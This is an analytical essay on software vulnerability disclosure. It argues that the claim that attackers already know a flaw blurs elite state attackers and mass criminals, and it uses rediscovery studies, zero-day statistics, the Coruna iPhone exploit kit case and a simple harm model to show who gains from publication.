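# Elite and mass attackers: who gains when dangerous knowledge is published

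## Which attackers are meant when people say "attackers already know it"

Software vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone break a program's security. The people who find them have argued for decades about whom to tell, because a description that helps an administrator protect a machine may also help a stranger break into it. One of the oldest arguments for telling everybody is that attackers already know about the flaw, so publishing it does no harm. But "attackers" covers intelligence agencies with thousands of staff, gangs that run extortion as a business, and amateurs running a program somebody else wrote. The amateurs may never have heard of a flaw that is common knowledge in an agency.

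### The vocabulary

In 2001, the security firm eEye found a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server software. An exploit is working code, or a method, that makes use of a vulnerability. The Code Red worm, a program that spread by itself from server to server that summer, contained an exploit for this one. Microsoft issued a patch, which is a vendor's correction, and it protected the servers whose owners installed it.

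A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before it is publicly known. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, relied on several. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still exploit wherever the fix is missing. The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, yet it took down monitoring computers at an idled American nuclear plant, according to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by outside experts who advise the US Defense Department. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) separately lists an intermediate category, flaws that someone has reported but that the vendor has not fully patched.

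Full disclosure means publishing the technical details of a vulnerability to everyone, whether or not a fix exists. The details sometimes include exploit code, as the pseudonymous researcher Weld Pond notes in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* For example, eEye published detailed accounts of the Code Red flaw, and critics blamed those accounts for helping a second worm. Limited disclosure means telling the vendor or a restricted group first, and publishing later or with less detail. Elias Levy (2001), who ran a mailing list on which researchers published flaws, reports that this worked badly for the ".htr" vulnerability in the same Microsoft software. Attackers built their own exploits without the full details, while few makers of scanners and intrusion detectors updated their products to spot the hole. Kaminsky (2008), in *This Was Not What I Had in Mind*, thought partial disclosure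 made sense only as a "call to arms", an announcement that a fault exists and that people must act. Kaminsky also worried that salesmen would use the time before the details came out to sell expensive gadgets to frightened customers.

### Some attackers, or all the ones who matter

The argument that attackers already know is older than computers. In the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs called it a fallacy that discussing weak locks openly teaches dishonesty, since rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". A century and a half later, the researcher Matt Blaze angered locksmiths by publishing a weakness in master-key systems. Schneier (2003) recounts in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for exploiting it as folklore for over a hundred years. After Code Red, eEye's Marc Maiffret used the same argument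 to defend the firm. Maiffret told a reporter for NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure* that almost all advisories are irrelevant to hackers because "a lot of these guys" have the same tools for finding flaws as eEye.

"Rogues", "criminals" and "a lot of these guys" don't specify how many attackers know, and the argument depends on that vagueness. It shifts between the claim that some attacker knows of the flaw before publication and the claim that the attackers who would do nearly all of the harm all know of it. Only the second claim would make publication harmless, but the evidence people offer usually supports only the first.

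Suppose that five groups know of a flaw and that 5,000 other people would use it if someone showed them how. It is true that attackers already know about the flaw, but publication can still multiply their number by about a thousand. The lock case was probably similar. Burglars who had already shared the method by word of mouth learned nothing from Blaze's paper, but a dishonest office worker who had never discussed locks with a burglar may well have learned a good deal.

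The two sides of the old debate can both be right because they are talking about different attackers. Marcus Ranum, who ran a network security company, told the Black Hat conference in 2000 that full disclosure encourages "armies of script kiddies" by handing them point-and-click tools, as Computerworld reported in *Debate erupts over disclosure of software security holes*. Script kiddies are people who run attack programs they could not write. Maiffret was talking about hackers who can find flaws for themselves.

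Getting from "some attacker knows" to "they all know" requires an extra premise, usually that knowledge spreads fast. A columnist for IT World Canada drew a grid in which none, some or all of the defenders know about a security hole, and none, some or all of the attackers do. The columnist ruled out the cases in which everybody on one side knows and nobody on the other does, on the grounds that word always gets around first, and concluded that full disclosure is the best path to safety. This argument depends heavily on how fast criminals share what they know. The grid also counts both one agency and ten thousand thieves as "some" attackers, although the harm in dispute is the spread of knowledge from the agency to the thieves.

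There is a little evidence on how quickly secret knowledge spreads among attackers. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, infiltrated a leading Russian cybercrime market and recorded when exploits first appeared for sale. All 55 were for vulnerabilities already listed in the US government's public database. The median exploit appeared 93 days after the public entry. For exploits in kits, which are ready-made packages that handle an attack from start to finish, the median was 294 days. If secret knowledge spread quickly, one would expect some exploits to appear in this market before the flaws were published. But the test is weaker than it looks, because sellers there advertise an exploit by the flaw's public catalogue number, so a flaw without a number could hardly have entered the sample. A seller who holds a real secret also has good reason not to advertise it.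 The data therefore support only the narrower claim that the exploits advertised to ordinary buyers were for flaws that were already public.

The argument that "attackers already know it" could also rest on the premise that the few who already know do most of the damage. That could be true of espionage. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that highly specialised groups account for only a small fraction of attacks, but those attacks could still do most of the damage, since one theft of military plans may do more harm than a great many infected home computers. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to argue for it case by case.

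Full disclosure has other defences that do not depend on this claim. The best known is Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). Schneier's main argument is that software companies used to ignore private reports, or call the flaws "theoretical", and began to fix them only when researchers published everything. Limited disclosure therefore works because companies know that full disclosure could follow. Schneier grants that the "bad guys" learn of a flaw along with everybody else, unless they knew beforehand, but judges that the benefits usually outweigh this harm. His argument can still hold if publication turns out to arm new people, whereas "attackers already know" is a claim that publication does no such harm.

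### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

An attacker who knows about a flaw may be unable or unwilling to use it. Knowledge of the flaw, a working exploit, the skill and staff to run an operation, and a motive are separate things.

The difficulty of turning knowledge of a flaw into an exploit used to protect people. In *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, an analyst at the research firm Securosis writes that "not all bad guys are created equal" and recalls that building an exploit from a published description was fairly hard before tools such as Metasploit, a widely used exploitation toolkit. Attackers can also buy or rent what they need. The Defense Science Board put the price of an attack toolkit at $40 to $4,000 and thought that such kits let almost anyone exploit any known and uncorrected vulnerability. In the market that Allodi watched, renting an exploit kit for three weeks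 cost about $700 on average, and a standalone exploit about $3,000. A renter can use an exploit without understanding the flaw.

Attackers need much more than an exploit to carry out an operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a campaign typically chains several techniques. Criminals must also reach vulnerable machines, keep their code from being recognised, and make money from the computers they infect. Kits help with part of this, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to stay inside one well-defended company for months.

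Motive matters more than the usual debate allows. The Defense Science Board, which divided threat into intent and capability, believed that the United States could still deter the most dangerous attacks only because the actors capable of them were a few states with much to lose. It warned that terrorist organisations and lone individuals would not be deterred. If that is right, the attackers most likely to already know about a flaw include some with strong reasons for restraint, so their knowledge is a poor guide to what would happen if everybody had it. An agency that has kept a flaw secret for years has probably never used it to steal from a small business, but many thieves would if they knew about it.

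An advisory without code provides knowledge, and one with code also provides an exploit. Neither provides staff or a motive. Publication should therefore most help people who already want to attack and have some competence, but lack the knowledge or an exploit.

### How analysts rank attackers

The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers, in three classes of two. Attackers in the lowest class rely on the work of others. Those in Tier I run malicious code that someone else developed, and those in Tier II can build their own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities. Attackers in the middle class find new flaws. Tier III attackers are skilled practitioners who use unknown malicious code, often to steal data and sell it to other criminals, while Tier IV attackers are well-funded teams, "criminal or state", that discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits together. Attackers in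 the top class create vulnerabilities where none existed. Tier V states tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery, and Tier VI states combine this with spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once. The board drew the tiers as a pyramid, with vast numbers of attackers in the bottom two and only a few states in the top two.

Nevo and colleagues devised RAND's scale to help AI companies protect their models from theft. It has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, each describing the maximum capability of one kind of operation.

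| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
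| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many of the leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget grows a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest. The levels are thresholds along a continuum, and a single scale cannot show funding, expertise, infrastructure and access separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scale ranks operations rather than actors. An experienced hacker who launches attacks at random counts as OC1 for that operation. The paper used the scale to estimate AI uplift and found no uniform pattern across the levels.

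This matters when investigators try to infer who the attacker is from the methods used. According to the Defense Science Board, high-tier groups use the lowest-tier methods that will do the job, partly to blend in with other attackers and keep their better techniques secret. Those methods are often enough. The Defense Department's own test teams invariably got into its networks with Tier I and II techniques. Some break-ins don't even require a software flaw. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting exposed passwords, exploiting bad configuration and deceiving employees as feasible even for OC1.

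Economists have mostly used just two groups. Allodi and colleagues contrast mass attackers, who go after many, possibly low-value, targets, with highly specialised groups that pick a few valuable ones, study them, find suitable zero-days and tailor the whole attack. Mass attackers seldom build anything themselves. They draw on a shared pool of exploits, much of it for sale, and put off adopting a new one while the old one still pays, which is why the economists call them work-averse. For these attackers, "they already know it" means, fairly concretely, that an exploit for the flaw is already in the pool.

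Organised crime falls between the two extremes. RAND puts the big criminal groups at OC3, the middle of its scale and below the standard operations of leading states. The Defense Science Board put the best criminal teams on the same tier as some states. The people who write and rent out exploit kits plausibly belong here too, and there are not many of them. Allodi found that only a few vendors sold kits in the Russian market, because a rental requires the customer to trust the seller for weeks. The market was also hard to enter. After the police arrested a prominent member in 2013, it expelled inactive members, and Allodi needed more than six months of activity in affiliated forums to get back in. Someone who says "criminals know about this flaw" could therefore easily be describing the vendors but almost none of their would-be customers.

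None of these rankings measures knowledge of a particular flaw. RAND's levels measure resources. The Defense Science Board's tiers come closer because they depend on whether a group uses, finds or creates vulnerabilities, but a team that can find new flaws may have spent the year looking at different software. OC3 includes disgruntled employees because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate, but an employee with no budget may know of a flaw that no agency has found.

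When someone says that a well-funded state "must already know", they are inferring this from its money and staff, often sensibly. The RAND team advises defenders to assume that capable actors hold methods nobody else has discovered, partly because many national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is good advice for defenders, who lose little by assuming the worst, but it is much weaker support for publishing a particular flaw on the ground that the other side already has it. The experts also agreed far more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5, the top of the scale.

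## What well-resourced groups know that others do not

A rich intelligence agency almost certainly holds some vulnerabilities unknown to the public. It is harder to say whether it holds the particular one a researcher is about to publish. That depends on how many the agency has and how often separate people find the same flaw, which researchers call rediscovery. Agencies don't publish their inventories, so for years people argued about this mostly from anecdotes. Two studies from 2017 provided much better data, but at first sight their results conflict sharply.

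### A private stock of exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 exploits collected between 2002 and 2016 by a private group of vulnerability researchers, given the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as a stand-in for what a sophisticated state might hold. The set leaves out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

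For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart tried to establish whether anyone outside BUSBY had since found and disclosed the flaw behind it, and when. The public still did not know about more than half of the flaws in March 2016, when the data end, so their full lifespans were unknown. To estimate the average, they borrowed the methods that demographers use for people who are still alive when a study ends. They fitted a model to the 127 exploits with usable dates, assuming that the risk of discovery stays constant over time. The estimated average life was 6.9 years from the day BUSBY found the flaw, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

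Knowing which undisclosed flaws stay secret longest would help both sides of the disclosure debate. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by operating system, type of flaw, type of exploit, and whether the source code was open or closed, and found no statistically significant difference in how long they stayed secret. Each category had so few recorded discoveries that they could easily have missed a real difference.

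They also calculated what share of the flaws in such a stock outsiders found and disclosed in a given period. The median was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for 90 days, and the total over the whole 14 years was about 40 percent. Anyone who quotes a rediscovery rate without the period can therefore make it look large or small.

### Bug reports at Google and Mozilla

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records of the flaws people reported to them, and counted a flaw as rediscovered when a second, separate party also reported it. Almost all of the 2,679 records concern high- or critical-severity flaws, but those for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, also include medium-severity ones. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent.

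| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures come from the October 2017 revision. In the July version, Herr and colleagues reported higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because they trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, although Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates. They also combined their rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the National Security Agency (NSA) held, and suggested that rediscovery of those vulnerabilities might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation from the revision because nobody outside the government knows what the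 agency's vulnerabilities are like.

The corrected rates are still rough. A second finder has little reason to report a flaw once the patch is out, and a criminal has no reason to report it at all, so the records miss many rediscoveries. They can miss even famous ones. Two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. Herr and colleagues think they probably underestimated the rate for reasons like these. But bug hunters also read each other's work, and after a striking find in one program, others look at the same code, so some of the "independent" discoveries weren't fully independent.

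### Why the two rates differ

The simplest explanation is that the researchers looked at different flaws. BUSBY selected its flaws for use in attacks and kept them secret. The flaws in the Chrome and Android records were found by company staff and by outsiders, many of whom hoped for credit or a bounty. They were all searching the same popular products, often with similar tools. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in both products came within a month of the first report. If two people find a flaw within weeks of each other, it was probably not very hard to find. An agency's long-kept secrets should include fewer such flaws, because easy ones tend to become public early.

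But part of the gap comes from how the rates were calculated. Herr and colleagues especially doubted that fewer than 1 percent of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days, since their own figures at three months were 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. Ablon and Bogart's 0.87 percent is a median over many short periods, which falls towards zero when discoveries are bunched together. For 30-day periods the median was zero, which means only that at least half of those periods passed without a discovery.

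The yearly figure has a milder version of the same problem. If the average life is 6.9 years and the risk is constant, about 13.5 percent of secrets should come to light in a year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice the median of 5.76 percent in the same study. The two calculations use somewhat different sets of exploits, and a median gives no extra weight to a bad year. Some years must have been bad, because the standard deviation across years was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median. A number nearer 13 percent is probably a better estimate of the risk to a single secret, and it is well inside the range that Herr and colleagues found.

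Neither study measured how much two hostile states' stocks overlap. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's collection with an adversary's but could not get one. They compared it with public discoveries instead, and they admit that treating public bug hunters as a guide to rival agencies is a weak assumption. Two agencies might overlap more than an agency and the public do, because they want to break into the same phones with the same techniques. They might overlap less if each has its own specialists and targets.

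### The chance that someone already holds a given flaw

Both rates give the chance that outsiders will find a flaw that somebody holds. A person deciding whether to publish a flaw they have found needs to know the chance that somebody else already holds it, which can be very different.

In 2016, for example, Android had 287 recorded high and critical vulnerabilities, by Herr and colleagues' count. If an agency had begun that year with ten secret Android flaws of this severity, outsiders would have found about two of them, at the Android rediscovery rate of 21.9 percent. The agency would then have known beforehand about less than 1 percent of the 287 flaws. If it had started with 100 secret flaws, the share would have been nearly 8 percent. At Ablon and Bogart's lower rate of 5.76 percent, the shares drop to 0.2 percent and 2 percent.

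The size of the stock therefore matters at least as much as the rediscovery rate, which has been the focus of the debate, and the public doesn't know the size. The number of agencies matters too, because the chance that at least one holds a given flaw is much higher with twenty agencies that have different collections than with one. The calculation also treats all 287 flaws alike, although others are more likely to know of a way to take over any phone from a web page than of a flaw that is hard to use. Even so, these figures make it unlikely that any particular agency already had an ordinary serious flaw when a researcher found it.

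Leaks occasionally reveal part of a state's stock of vulnerabilities. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released tools stolen from the NSA. Herr and colleagues note that other people had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the vendor had patched it. They warn against reading much into that rate, because nobody knows what else the agency had.

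### Zero-days that investigators caught

Google's threat intelligence team counts the zero-days that it or others catch attackers using. It uses a slightly wider definition than usual, which includes any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report 90 zero-days for 2025, the latest full year, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

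Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. It linked 18 of those, definitely or probably, to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. State espionage groups accounted for 15, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026), and criminals after money for the remaining nine. This was the first year in which vendors accounted for more than states did. Vendors also led by 15 to 12 when only firm attributions were counted, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. Among the state groups, those linked to China used the most, at least ten.

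These totals establish that some attackers have real secrets and use them every year. They omit zero-days that nobody caught or that remain unused, so they undercount what attackers know. Investigators also could not identify the user in more than half of the cases. Some of the secrets are very damaging flaws. The majority of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most in 2023 began as zero-days, so some attacker knew about them before the public did (Schneier on Security, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, 2024).

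The split also shows that an attacker can use a secret without the skill to find one. A spyware vendor's customer needs money and a willing seller. Charrier and colleagues say that the vendors have given a wider range of customers access to zero-days than ever before. They also suspect that Chinese espionage groups, which once guarded their exploits closely, now share them among otherwise separate teams. In July 2025 a financially motivated group with prominent members in Russia used a zero-day to break into its targets, something Google had never seen it do. Other attackers exploited the same flaw in the same period, apparently including a second Russian group that mixes crime with espionage. A common supplier seems more likely than separate discoveries.

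States can also steal material that helps them make new discoveries. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese spies took intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code and development documents. A team with a product's private source code may find flaws that outsiders would struggle to see.

### Whether AI has raised rediscovery

Both 2017 studies describe a time when people searched for flaws by hand or with fuzzers, programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart suggested that collisions may be rare partly because private and public researchers use different techniques. AI models could make collisions more common, since anyone can give the same model much the same request.

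Some people who handle vulnerability reports for open-source software think that flaws found with AI are already easy for others to find. In April 2026 a maintainer wrote on a public security mailing list that it was tempting to treat any such flaw as trivially discoverable and to stop bothering with embargoes, the periods of secrecy in which vendors prepare a fix. In the same exchange, archived by Openwall (2026), another participant agreed that people should consider these flaws already publicly known. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software for Red Hat's version of Linux, added that the team there was seeing several independent groups, all using AI models, report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. People still disagreed about whether to abandon embargoes. When a company objected in May that publishing such reports immediately was careless, Bachmeyer (2026) cited Lang's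 observation in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

This is good evidence that AI-assisted searchers often find the same flaws, but it doesn't establish a rate, because nobody in the exchange counted how many AI-found flaws had a second finder or compared them with flaws found in other ways. The duplicates also came from people who report what they find. If attackers use the same models, several of them may well already have a flaw that an AI found last week, so "attackers already know it" has become more plausible for flaws of that kind. Old secrets that specialists found by patient manual work have not necessarily become as exposed. Some of those will also be found as the models improve, in which case the average life of 6.9 years, estimated from exploits collected up to 2016, is now too long.

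### Why owners use a secret sparingly

Every use of a zero-day gives somebody a chance to notice it. If the target or a security company captures the exploit, the vendor can write a patch, and the attacker starts to lose access to every machine that runs the software, including those it was saving for later. If each target has a 1 percent chance of detecting and reporting the attack, an agency that attacks 20 people has an 18 percent chance of losing the exploit, and one that attacks 1,000 is almost certain to lose it.

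The agency stands to lose years of access. It can replace the exploit, sometimes quickly. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. But people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a suitable flaw generally takes longer, and the agency may have no other exploit for the software its target runs. Holding an exploit in reserve is also risky, since an outsider may find the flaw before the agency has used it. A higher rediscovery rate would therefore push owners to use their exploits sooner and more widely.

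Criminals often have less reason to be careful. In 2025 extortionists exploited flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, and later emailed executives at many organisations claiming to have stolen their data. Once the thieves have the data, they care much less whether Oracle fixes the flaws.

If an agency is using a software flaw against 20 diplomats, nearly everyone else who runs the software is about as safe as if no attacker knew about the flaw. They become less safe when people who want to attack everybody learn about it, which can happen without anyone publishing it.

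### How an iPhone exploit kit reached thieves

The best-documented recent case is a set of tools for breaking into iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three successive users in one year. The kit contained 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, and covered versions of Apple's iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Simply visiting a malicious web page could infect an iPhone running one of those versions.

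Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies used the same framework on many hacked Ukrainian websites, delivering it only to chosen iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China had put the kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance, and was attacking visitors with vulnerable iPhones wherever they were. The software it installed stole cryptocurrency and searched people's notes for phrases such as "bank account". Google noted that this software lacked the functions expected from a surveillance vendor. The mobile security firm iVerify called the activity the first known mass attack on iPhones, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals,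 research says* (2026).

How Google obtained the kit shows why its earlier users had been careful. Google got only parts of one chain from the surveillance customer. From the suspected spies, it got three of the exploits that break into the browser before their server went offline. It got the whole kit from the thieves, who had left a debugging version on one of their sites. The developers' internal code names were readable in that version, which is how Google learned what the kit was probably called.

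Coruna's origin is less certain. iVerify's cofounder Rocky Cole told Wired that the kit cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools that others have publicly attributed to the US government, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Two former employees of L3Harris, an American military contractor, told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of Coruna, according to an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Peter Williams, a former general manager of that division, is serving a seven-year sentence for selling eight hacking tools to a Russian broker for $1.3 million, according to a summary on daily.dev. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* points out that nobody has established how the kit got out, though Schneier on Security connects these facts and says that an employee seems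 to have sold it to the Russian government. Google says only that the kit's spread suggests an active market in "second hand" exploits.

Other exploits have spread much as Coruna did. Two weeks after that account, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described another set of iPhone exploits, which several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had been using in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. Theft had passed secrets to less well-resourced groups before, most famously when the Shadow Brokers leak made the WannaCry worm possible. Trade probably does the same with less publicity. The flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders survived for only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers had other customers, although the study mentions just five such purchases.

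People who capture attack code can learn from it as well as use it. Coruna's developers had documented their work thoroughly in English and built parts of it as reusable modules. Google warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can combine them with newly discovered flaws, so the techniques remain useful even after the original 23 flaws are patched.

In January 2024, Apple patched the newest browser flaw that the Coruna kit used. Google first saw the kit in use more than a year later, so the thieves were attacking people who had not updated their phones. The flaw was an n-day, and its existence had been public for nearly two years when the fake finance sites appeared. As far as Google's record shows, the thieves got a finished exploit that a much better-funded team had made, rather than building their own from the public information.

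## A model of who gains from publication

A secret can reach thieves without publication, as the iPhone kit did, but publication makes it available to every thief at once. Defenders can also learn from it what to fix. Which effect is larger depends on a few quantities, and a short calculation shows which of them matter most.

### The calculation

For each group of attackers, multiply four numbers, and then add up the groups:

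expected harm = number of attackers × share able and willing to use the flaw × targets each one reaches × harm per target

Publication raises the share of potential attackers who are able and willing to use the flaw. The increase is largest among those who knew least, because they have the most to learn. A patch reduces the number of targets each kind of attacker can reach.

Elite and mass attackers differ in the last two numbers as well as in knowledge. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attacks that take no extra effort per victim reach orders of magnitude more people than targeted attacks do, so a targeted attacker needs victims worth much more than average.

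Here is an invented example, with harm counted per month in arbitrary units. Three of ten elite groups know about the flaw, and none of the 5,000 mass attackers do. After publication, all ten elite groups and 2% of the mass attackers use it.

| Group | Attackers | Able and willing | Targets each | Harm per target | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite, before publication | 10 | 30% | 20 | 100 | 6,000 |
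| Mass, before publication | 5,000 | 0% | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| Elite, after publication | 10 | 100% | 20 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Mass, after publication | 5,000 | 2% | 500 | 1 | 50,000 |

If nobody patches, publication raises harm from 6,000 to 70,000. If a share *p* of the targets have the patch, harm is 70,000 × (1 − *p*), which falls back to 6,000 when *p* is about 91%.

At that point the total harm is the same as before, but different people bear it. The elite groups' victims suffer 1,714 units instead of 6,000, and the mass attackers' victims suffer 4,286 instead of nothing. Publication has made a few diplomats and companies safer and many ordinary users less safe.

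The real transfer could easily be larger, because the people with the most to lose tend to patch first. Suppose 95% of the elite groups' targets have the patch, but only 88% of other attackers' targets do. Harm from elite groups then falls to 1,000, while harm from mass attackers is 6,000. *Network Security*, by Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, includes a related problem in its model of a software firm's choices. Disclosing a flaw and issuing an update protects only the customers who install the update, while the disclosure helps hackers work out how to attack the rest.

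### What the answer depends on

The 30% and the 2% are guesses, so this table shows how changing them affects the share of targets that must be patched for publication to break even.

| Elite groups that already know | No mass attackers join | 0.2% join | 2% join | 10% join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 70% | 76% | 91% | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 83% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 71% | 93% |

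In the bottom row, "attackers already know it" is completely true of the elite groups, but harm still rises from 20,000 to 70,000 if 2% of the mass attackers join in. 71% of targets would then have to install the patch to bring harm back to 20,000.

The 2% is also the easier number to get wrong by a factor of ten. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. A pet's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out a million pets' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth. By this reasoning, many of the 5,000 could read about a flaw and sensibly ignore it. If only 0.2% use it, the break-even point drops from 91% to 76%.

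But a month is too short to judge publication, because patching takes time and secrets can last for years. If harm falls in proportion as machines are patched, and every machine is eventually patched, total harm after publication is 70,000 units times the average number of months a machine waits for the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry figure of about 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector. At that average, total harm is roughly 145,000 units, equal to about two years of harm at the original 6,000 a month.

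So if three elite groups are using the flaw and would otherwise have kept it secret for more than two years, publication reduces total harm in this example, even though it causes severe harm in the first months. Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a secret exploit at 6.9 years, well over that threshold. But if no group is using the flaw, publication prevents no such harm, and all 145,000 units of harm are new.

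The two-year figure also assumes that the number of mass attackers stays at 100. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) instead models flaws that, until they are patched, attract new attackers at a rate that depends on how many are already exploiting them. A few flaws that take unusually long to patch can then be exploited so often that the average number of exploits per flaw has no finite value. If flaws behave like that, the average time to patch is a poor guide to how much exploitation to expect, because the slowest cases matter most.

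### Rescorla's test

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the best-known sceptical treatment of disclosure, centres on whether anyone is already using the flaw. It compares two histories of a vulnerability. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the vendor, which publishes an advisory and a fix together. Attackers then learn of the flaw, and intrusions rise and eventually fall. The cost of this public exploitation is *C*<sub>pub</sub>. In the second, a malicious hacker finds the flaw and exploits it with a few associates until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes and the public phase still follows, so the total cost is *C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>, where *C*<sub>priv</sub> is the cost of private exploitation.

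Now imagine a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find the flaw. Reporting it costs *C*<sub>pub</sub> for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless a malicious hacker finds the same flaw later, which happens with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>. Reporting therefore reduces expected harm only if

*p*<sub>r</sub> × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Whether reporting is worthwhile depends heavily on the length of the private phase. In the invented example, *C*<sub>pub</sub> is 145,000 and three elite groups together do 6,000 units of private harm a month. If the private phase lasts about a month, which is how long secrets take to leak according to an estimate Rescorla cites, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of malicious rediscovery exceeds 96%. If it lasts 6.9 years, the chance need only exceed 23%. Rediscovery rates in the 2017 studies fall on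 both sides of 23%, depending on the software and the period, and many of the people who made the rediscoveries were not malicious.

Rescorla estimated *p*<sub>r</sub>, the chance that somebody will rediscover a particular flaw, by asking whether people were using up the supply of flaws. If researchers find flaws in random order, *p*<sub>r</sub> is no greater than the fraction of a program's flaws that people will ever find. In a program with a nearly endless supply, *p*<sub>r</sub> would be close to zero, and fixing one flaw would leave attackers with plenty of others.

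Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003, to track discoveries in particular releases of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. He found no significant slowdown as the programs aged. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Fitting a curve to all the flaws, a method biased towards finding a decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were equally consistent with no decline.

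Delaying the harm has some value even if malicious hackers would eventually find every flaw. Rescorla calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, malicious discovery would have to be 12% more costly than benign discovery to justify reporting a flaw now. At 12% a year, it would have to be about 52% more costly. He thought both differences unlikely, because people would soon notice heavy private exploitation.

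That last step now looks weaker, because it may hold for gangs that attack everyone they can but not for agencies that use their secrets sparingly. Rescorla does treat a flaw already under attack as a different case, since disclosing it has an immediate benefit. He advises researchers who see no sign of attack to assume they are the first to find the flaw. This fits the earlier estimate that a given agency probably doesn't already know of an ordinary serious flaw when a researcher finds it.

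The attackers in this account differ in what they know but hardly in skill. The private group is a subset of the public one. Rescorla expects private exploiters to hit more valuable machines, but adds that these machines often take days or weeks to patch, so they are also exposed to everyone else just after disclosure. He also notes that intrusions stay fairly low until somebody releases a tool. But the inequality doesn't distinguish a bare description from a tool, so researchers can't use it to decide how much detail to publish.

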